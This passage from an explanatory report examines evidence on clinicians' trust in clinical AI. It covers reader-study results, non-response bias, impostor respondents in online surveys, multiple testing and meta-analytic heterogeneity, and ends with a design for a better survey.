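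The radiologists' skill without AI did not reliably predict how much they gained from it either. Weaker readers improved more, but a radiologist who happens to misjudge an X-ray badly will usually do better on the same X-ray the next time, with or without AI, an effect known as regression to the mean. When the researchers measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another, the link was no longer significant. Earlier claims that weak readers gain most may partly reflect this effect.

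More experienced dermatologists resisted wrong AI advice slightly better but accepted right advice slightly less often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points among those with up to five years of experience and by 1.1 points among the rest, a difference that was not significant. Training in a subject may matter more than years of practice. Pesapane describes a July 2026 study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists toward that of breast specialists.

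Familiarity is the hardest of the three to judge. Earlier use of AI tools did not predict which of the 140 radiologists gained from AI advice, and the dermatologists' liking for technology did not predict their trust or reliance. The best evidence that familiarity helps is still Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues' experiment on withheld advice, but the clinicians in it who had experience with AI were also older and more often physicians.

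Familiarity may even lead clinicians to rely on AI more than is good for patients. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* suggests that an expert who starts out too sceptical may come to rely on a tool too much as confidence in it grows. Testing this would require following readers through months of ordinary work, which none of the experiments did. Pesapane recommends writing a one-line note each time the radiologist overrules the AI or the AI overrules the radiologist. Checking these notes against patients' later diagnoses could help by showing which of the two was right more often.

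## How far the findings apply beyond the people who answered

Clinicians' stated trust in AI doesn't always match what they do with its advice. It also may not reflect what other clinicians think, because the people who answer surveys about AI are seldom a random sample of their profession. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (Hwang, Hejazian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 surveys of physicians and trainees published between 2018 and 2024. All were cross-sectional and used convenience samples from the mailing lists of professional societies or institutions. In 99 of them, the researchers warned that people with strong opinions about AI, or more knowledge or use of it, may have been more likely to reply.

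### Who answers

At MD Anderson, Schadler and colleagues received 227 answers from about 2,000 eligible staff, and 132 of those 227 (58%) used AI frequently. Nobody knows how often the other 1,773 used it. The share of frequent users among all staff is

$$p = r\,p_1 + (1-r)\,p_0$$

where $r$ is the response rate (about 0.11), $p_1$ is the share among people who replied (0.58) and $p_0$ is the unknown share among people who did not. If none of the 1,773 used AI frequently, the true figure would be 132 of 2,000, or about 7%. If all of them did, it would be 1,905 of 2,000, or about 95%. Without some assumption about the people who didn't reply, the survey can't rule out anything in between.

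The usual 95% confidence interval around 58%, from about 52% to 64%, does not account for this problem. It covers only the chance variation in a random sample, and the MD Anderson respondents were not a random sample.

Neither extreme is believable. A more useful estimate accounts for how much more likely frequent users were to reply than their colleagues. If they were $k$ times as likely, frequent users make up 132 / (132 + 95$k$) of all staff, where 132 respondents were frequent users and 95 were not.

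| Frequent users' chance of replying, compared with others | Frequent users among all staff |
|---|---|
| Half as high | 74% |
| The same | 58% |
| Twice as high | 41% |
| Three times as high | 32% |
| Five times as high | 22% |

An e-mail about AI probably attracts people who use it, so the true figure is more likely below 58% than above it. Schadler and colleagues point out that many non-users also replied, which is evidence against a very large bias. It seems reasonable to assume that frequent users were one to three times as likely to reply as other staff, which would put them at roughly a third to three-fifths of the staff. The range depends on this judgement about $k$, and someone who thinks that busy, uninterested doctors almost never answer such e-mails would estimate a lower share.

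The width of the range without assumptions always equals the share of people who did not reply. A small survey with a high response rate can therefore reveal more about its population than a large one with a low response rate:

| Survey | Replies | Result among respondents | Possible range among everyone invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| European radiology society, 2018 | 675 of about 24,000 | 20% used AI | 0.6% to 98% |
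| MD Anderson, 2025 | 227 of about 2,000 | 58% used AI frequently | 7% to 95% |
| US oncologists, 2022–23 | 204 of about 387 | 28% could judge how representative a model's data were | 15% to 62% |
| Luxembourg oncologists, 2026 | 25 of 42 | 84% supported AI for decision support | 50% to 90% |

At least half of Luxembourg's oncologists and oncology trainees supported AI as a decision-support tool, even if none of the 17 who did not reply did. The US researchers invited a random sample, so their range applies to American oncologists in general, with some added sampling uncertainty.

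Non-response can distort links between answers as well as percentages, and distorted links matter more for explaining trust. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 clinicians, half use a clinical AI tool and half trust AI, with no connection between the two, so each combination contains 250 people. If 30% of those who both use and trust AI reply to a survey because the subject appeals to them, but only 10% of everyone else replies, the researchers would receive 75 replies from users who trust AI and 25 from each of the other three groups. Trust would appear to be 75% among users and 50% among non-users, an odds ratio of 3, even though using the tool had no effect on trust. If disappointed users were instead the most likely to reply, use would appear to reduce trust.

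The published figures don't show whether people interested in AI were more likely to answer any particular survey, but some answers suggest that respondents were unusually interested in it. In the 2018 European survey, Codari and colleagues asked what role radiologists would play in developing and validating AI, and not one of the 675 respondents chose the option "none".

### Whether the respondents are clinicians

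Surveys by professional societies at least start from a list of members. For a survey in the *British Journal of Radiology*, Alarifi instead recruited 322 "board-certified radiologists" in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. About 83% expected AI to have a significant effect on radiology. Respondents younger than 40 were more optimistic and more familiar with AI tools than older ones, but made more mistakes when assessing misleading AI output.

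If the respondents were radiologists, these results would support the view that trust falls with years of practice. The abstract does not describe how Alarifi checked their certification, though a check may have taken place.

When a survey recruits a rare group through an online marketplace, most participants can be impostors even if most people answer the screening question honestly. *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) describes this problem on Mechanical Turk. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 workers, including 50 radiologists, and 99% of the others answer honestly when asked whether they are radiologists. The remaining 1%, about 1,000 people, claim to be radiologists to get into the paid survey. As a result, roughly 95% of the people who enter the survey are not radiologists.

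The figure of 322 radiologists is surprisingly high. One estimate puts the platform's workforce at 100,000 to 200,000, so radiologists would make up one in every 310 to 620 workers. Only one in several thousand American adults is a radiologist, and few people on a radiologist's salary have reason to look for small paid tasks. The figure is somewhat less implausible because more people work on the platform over time than at any one moment.

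Even honest workers may answer carelessly. Kay (2025) gave Mechanical Turk workers pairs of contradictory statements, and in over 96% of the pairs, workers who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the other. Attention-check questions did not solve the problem, and Kay concluded that data from the platform "simply cannot be trusted".

Some papers are less pessimistic about online samples. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2025) found that ordinary workers missed many attention checks and tended to tick the same answer all the way down a page, but that "master" workers, who have a special status on the platform, were acceptable for some studies. In *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, Cuskley and Sulik (2024) argue that researchers can collect good data online with considerable work, though doing so may cost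 as much as an in-person study. Researchers surveying radiologists would also have to verify that the respondents are radiologists.

Impostors would probably bias the results toward the public's attitudes. Among the Polish public, trust in AI for health questions fell steeply with age, much more than among doctors in most surveys. A sample with many laypeople could therefore show a clear age gap even if young and old radiologists trusted AI equally. People who tick "agree" throughout would also appear familiar with AI and optimistic about it, creating a link between familiarity and trust.

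False respondents are a problem outside Mechanical Turk too. *Exploring Methods to Mitigate Fraud in Web-Based Surveys* (Ennis, Renner and colleagues, 2025) describes two surveys of clinicians about contraception or abortion care. In the Canadian survey, professional organisations sent out the link, and the invitation did not mention the C$50 gift card. After removing duplicates and similar problems, the researchers judged 415 of the remaining 915 responses (45%) to be fraudulent. Some came from supposed specialists whose stated registration didn't fit their specialty. Sensible free-text answers were the best sign of a real clinician.

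The Australian researchers had advertised payment and recruited through social media. They checked each respondent's name and postcode against the public register of health practitioners. Of the 5,598 people who started the survey, 2,547 (45.5%) could not be verified or did not continue, and the final analysis included 1,521.

Talking to participants is not always enough to verify who they are. In a study described in *Flagged for Fraud*, three people passed screening by telephone or video while posing as a neurologist with 20 years' experience, a psychiatrist and a hospital administrator. They kept their cameras off in interviews, and the investigators became suspicious only when details the three had given at different stages did not match.

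Ennis and colleagues say that paying participants and using a general link that anyone can forward both raise the risk of impostors. They suggest a prize draw as a safer reward, but *Imposter Participants in Online Nursing Research* describes a researcher who was astonished that impostors had enrolled for a draw they might not win. The European survey of 2018 also used a general link, but it gave people little reason to cheat. The US oncology survey offered a gift card, but only to oncologists the researchers had selected by name, so a stranger could not simply sign up.

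### How many comparisons the researchers made

Even genuine and typical respondents can produce misleading results if researchers compare enough subgroups. When no real difference exists, a test at the 5% level still gives a significant result one time in 20. If researchers run 20 independent tests and there is nothing to find, the probability of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

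At MD Anderson, Schadler and colleagues compared four traits (gender, age group, clinical or research work, and faculty or trainee status) on 16 outcomes, from frequency of use to optimism about AI, for a total of 64 tests. If none of these traits mattered, about three tests would be significant by chance, and the probability of at least one would be about 96%. The methods section describes no adjustment for multiple testing.

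The researchers also used ChatGPT in an exploratory phase to look for patterns and plan the analysis. Choosing tests after looking for patterns in the same data makes false positives even more likely, because unpromising comparisons are dropped and never counted.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0008 for 64 tests. The gap between men and women in frequent use (p = 0.0017) narrowly misses that threshold, but it is probably real, because the correction is strict when outcomes overlap and men also reported more advanced knowledge of AI in the 2019 international survey. There is much weaker evidence that women use AI more for summarising (p = 0.017) or that men use it more for data analysis (p = 0.012).

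In a table on the use of ChatGPT in gynaecological oncology, Yalçın and colleagues make 28 comparisons between respondents with less than five years in practice and the rest. Four are significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce one or two. If the tests were independent, chance would produce four or more about one time in 20, so at least one of the differences is probably real. It is hard to tell which, because none of the four passes the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0018.

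The abstract also reverses one of the four. According to the abstract, more experienced respondents were more likely to use ChatGPT for writing. In the table, 21 of the 43 less experienced respondents (49%) did so, compared with 20 of the other 68 (29%).

This result also shows why significant differences in small samples tend to overstate the true difference. With groups of 43 and 68, a difference near the middle of the scale has to reach about 19 percentage points to be significant. If the true difference were 10 points, every significant result in the right direction would be nearly double that or more. The gap would then seem to have shrunk in a later, larger survey.

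Few surveys in this field seem to adjust for multiple tests. The survey of Polish pathologists did so by using a stricter significance threshold. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* had one main question, chosen in advance, and reports a q-value next to each p-value. A q-value estimates the share of false positives among results at least as strong as the one in question. For example, brain-imaging specialists and other readers differed slightly in their trust in the tool when it contradicted them, with a p-value of 0.54 and a q-value of 0.90.

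### Other countries, hospitals and specialties

Even a survey with a good response rate applies directly only to the population it sampled. In the 2018 European survey, the number of respondents from each country closely tracked the number of members there (Spearman correlation 0.82). This partly answers the complaint about the survey's 2.8% response rate, because no single country dominated. But it doesn't show that the members who replied within a country, such as Italy, resembled those who didn't.

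In the 2019 international survey, 83% of respondents worked in Europe and 6% in North America, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *40% of radiologists fear being replaced by AI, survey says*. Fear of replacement was not associated with region, though 64 North Americans are too few to detect a modest difference. The reported response rate of 3.9% is also uncertain. *An international survey on AI in radiology in 1,041 radiologists* recruited by e-mailing about 20,600 members of the Dutch, Italian and French societies, but also by advertising through websites, social media and the researchers' own contacts. Nobody can count how many people saw the advertisements, so a range like the one for MD Anderson can't be calculated.

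Other international samples represent few countries well. Yalçın and colleagues had respondents from eight countries, but nearly all were in Türkiye. Five countries, including Austria, contributed one person each, and statistical weighting can't make a single respondent represent a country. Eren Güzel and Bozer note that the literature as a whole has the opposite skew, with most studies coming from high-income Western countries.

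Large academic hospitals are also over-represented. In the survey by Yalçın and colleagues, 87% of respondents worked at academic institutions. In the 2018 European survey, half worked at universities or teaching hospitals and 12% in private practice. Codari and colleagues attribute the large academic share to greater interest in AI at such centres. A radiologist in a small private practice may have fewer AI tools and no colleague who tests them, and could trust AI more or less as a result. In *Perceptions and Realities*, Fisher, Harbour and colleagues (2025) surveyed 253 imaging professionals in the United States and found that their views differed by facility size, age and role. Schadler and colleagues say that their findings from MD Anderson, a single specialist cancer centre, describe the respondents, not other clinicians there or elsewhere.

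In 15 of the studies that Hwang and colleagues reviewed, radiologists and pathologists knew more about AI than other physicians but were not significantly more worried about losing their jobs. Findings about radiologists' job worries may therefore apply to oncologists better than findings about radiologists' knowledge of AI. Findings about trust in a particular tool probably apply least, since oncologists don't use a lung-nodule detector, for example, the way radiologists do.

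### How quickly results go out of date

In the 2023 survey of Chinese oncologists, 12.8% used ChatGPT. By early 2026, all 25 respondents in Luxembourg had used a language model. Even if none of the 17 Luxembourg oncologists who didn't reply had used one, the share there would be 60%. These figures show that a figure from 2023 would poorly describe oncologists in Europe now. They don't measure growth, because the surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China.

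The largest comparison of language-model users and non-users among radiologists, by Xia and colleagues, has the same weakness, because its few early users were probably unusual. A study now would compare a large majority who use the technology with a small minority who have avoided it, and the result could be quite different.

Questionnaires become dated. Yalçın and colleagues asked in mid-2025 which version of ChatGPT people used, and 45% chose the free version, which the form labelled GPT-3.5. OpenAI had already replaced GPT-3.5 in the free service in 2024, so those respondents were describing a newer system.

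Opinions may change more slowly than use does, but they do change. *AI literacy and competency in nursing education*, a 2025 meta-analysis of nurses and nursing students, found that year of publication was the only study characteristic tested that explained part of the difference in attitudes between studies.

### How much the surveys disagree

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, which is useful only if the studies measured roughly the same thing. Hwang and colleagues estimated that 19.6% of physicians and trainees have high knowledge of AI, 48% medium and 36.3% low. These percentages add up to 104% because they come from different sets of studies.

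To describe disagreement between studies, researchers use a statistic called I², the share of the variation in results that chance alone doesn't explain:

$$I^2 = \frac{Q - (k-1)}{Q}$$

Here $Q$ measures how far the studies' results lie from their average, and $k$ is the number of studies. If only chance made the results vary, $Q$ would be about $k-1$. In the nursing meta-analysis, $Q$ was 381.9 and I² was 96.1%, which implies 16 studies. The observed $Q$ was therefore about 25 times the 15 or so expected from chance alone.

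Hwang and colleagues found that studies of physicians' knowledge of AI disagreed widely, with I² values between 97.5% and 98.8%, where anything above 75% counts as high. Grouping the studies by country, by specialty, or by whether respondents were physicians or trainees barely reduced the disagreement. Something else must separate the studies, such as the wording of the questions, the year or how respondents were recruited. Of the 76 studies that measured knowledge, 66 relied on self-ratings.

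I² can be close to 100% even when results differ by only a few points, if every study is large. In the nursing studies, though, the results differ widely. The average attitude score was 71%, and the confidence interval of 63% to 78% covers only the uncertainty in that average. Based on the published spread between studies, a new survey could plausibly give any result from about 40% to nearly 100%, so a hospital's own staff could score far from the average.

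Those data are about nurses, and Hwang's data are about knowledge. None of these reviews gives a pooled estimate of how far oncologists trust clinical AI. For radiologists, Hwang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 19 surveys, in which respondents were excited about AI's potential but reserved about its effect on their profession. A pooled percentage for trust would be hard to interpret anyway, since 101 of the 115 surveys in Hwang's review asked about AI in general and 14 about a specific application.

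*Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap* found no Italian study that used a random, representative sample. It calls for such samples and for studies that follow people over time.

### What the surveys are still good for

Some of the figures avoid the problem of non-response altogether, because the British censuses were complete. They don't measure anyone's trust, however.

Other conclusions hold even under very pessimistic assumptions. At MD Anderson, about 210 respondents (93%) wanted training in AI. Even if none of the 1,773 others did, that would be enough students to plan a first course. Hwang and colleagues found strong demand for training in 42 studies, so other hospitals can expect something similar.

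A biased sample can also show a real trend. Between the 2018 and 2024 European surveys, the share of respondents who used AI rose from 20% to 48%. If users were twice as likely as non-users to reply in both years, the true figures would be about 11% and 31%, still a large rise. Non-response could explain the whole increase only if users' likelihood of replying, relative to non-users, was about three and a half times as high in 2024 as in 2018. That seems unlikely, although the mix of professions in the sample also changed.

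Some findings recur across countries. In 18 of the studies that Hwang and colleagues reviewed, most respondents (64% to 86%) said that if they disagreed with an AI recommendation, they would follow their own judgement or ask a senior colleague. In 21 studies that examined both knowledge and attitudes, people who understood AI better were more receptive to it. This agreement is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can't remove a bias that all the surveys share. If people interested in AI are both better informed about it and more likely to reply in every country, surveys in every country will show the same link between understanding and receptiveness.

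### What a better survey would contain

Researchers have already used most of the methods a better survey would need, but not together. A better survey would take a random sample from a complete list, such as a national register of radiologists or oncologists, and invite each person by name with a personal link. It would invite a disproportionately large number of people from small hospitals and private practices, then weight the results to correct for this. Researchers could also use the register to verify respondents' identities.

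Some people would still not reply, and a short follow-up of a random few of them would improve the estimate more than thousands of extra volunteers would. If Schadler and colleagues had telephoned a random 100 of the 1,773 people who did not answer, and all 100 had replied, 40 of them saying they used AI frequently, the estimate for all staff would be 42%. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 34% to 51%, instead of a possible range from 7% to 95%. Two questions are easier to answer than 16, but some of the 100 would still not respond, which would widen the interval.

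The questionnaire would name a particular tool and task, and measure trust on a tested scale. It would have separate questions on use of the tool, knowledge of AI, age, years in practice and use of language models. It would also cover general confidence with technology, which may explain several of the links between the other answers. The researchers would choose one main comparison in advance and publish it whatever the result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% trust, they would need about 390 users of the tool and 390 non-users. If half of those invited replied, they would need to send roughly 1,550 invitations.

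The same people would answer again a year later, after some hospitals had introduced the tool and others had not. A few hundred of them would also read test cases with the tool's advice, some of it wrong, so that the researchers could compare each person's trust score with their decisions.
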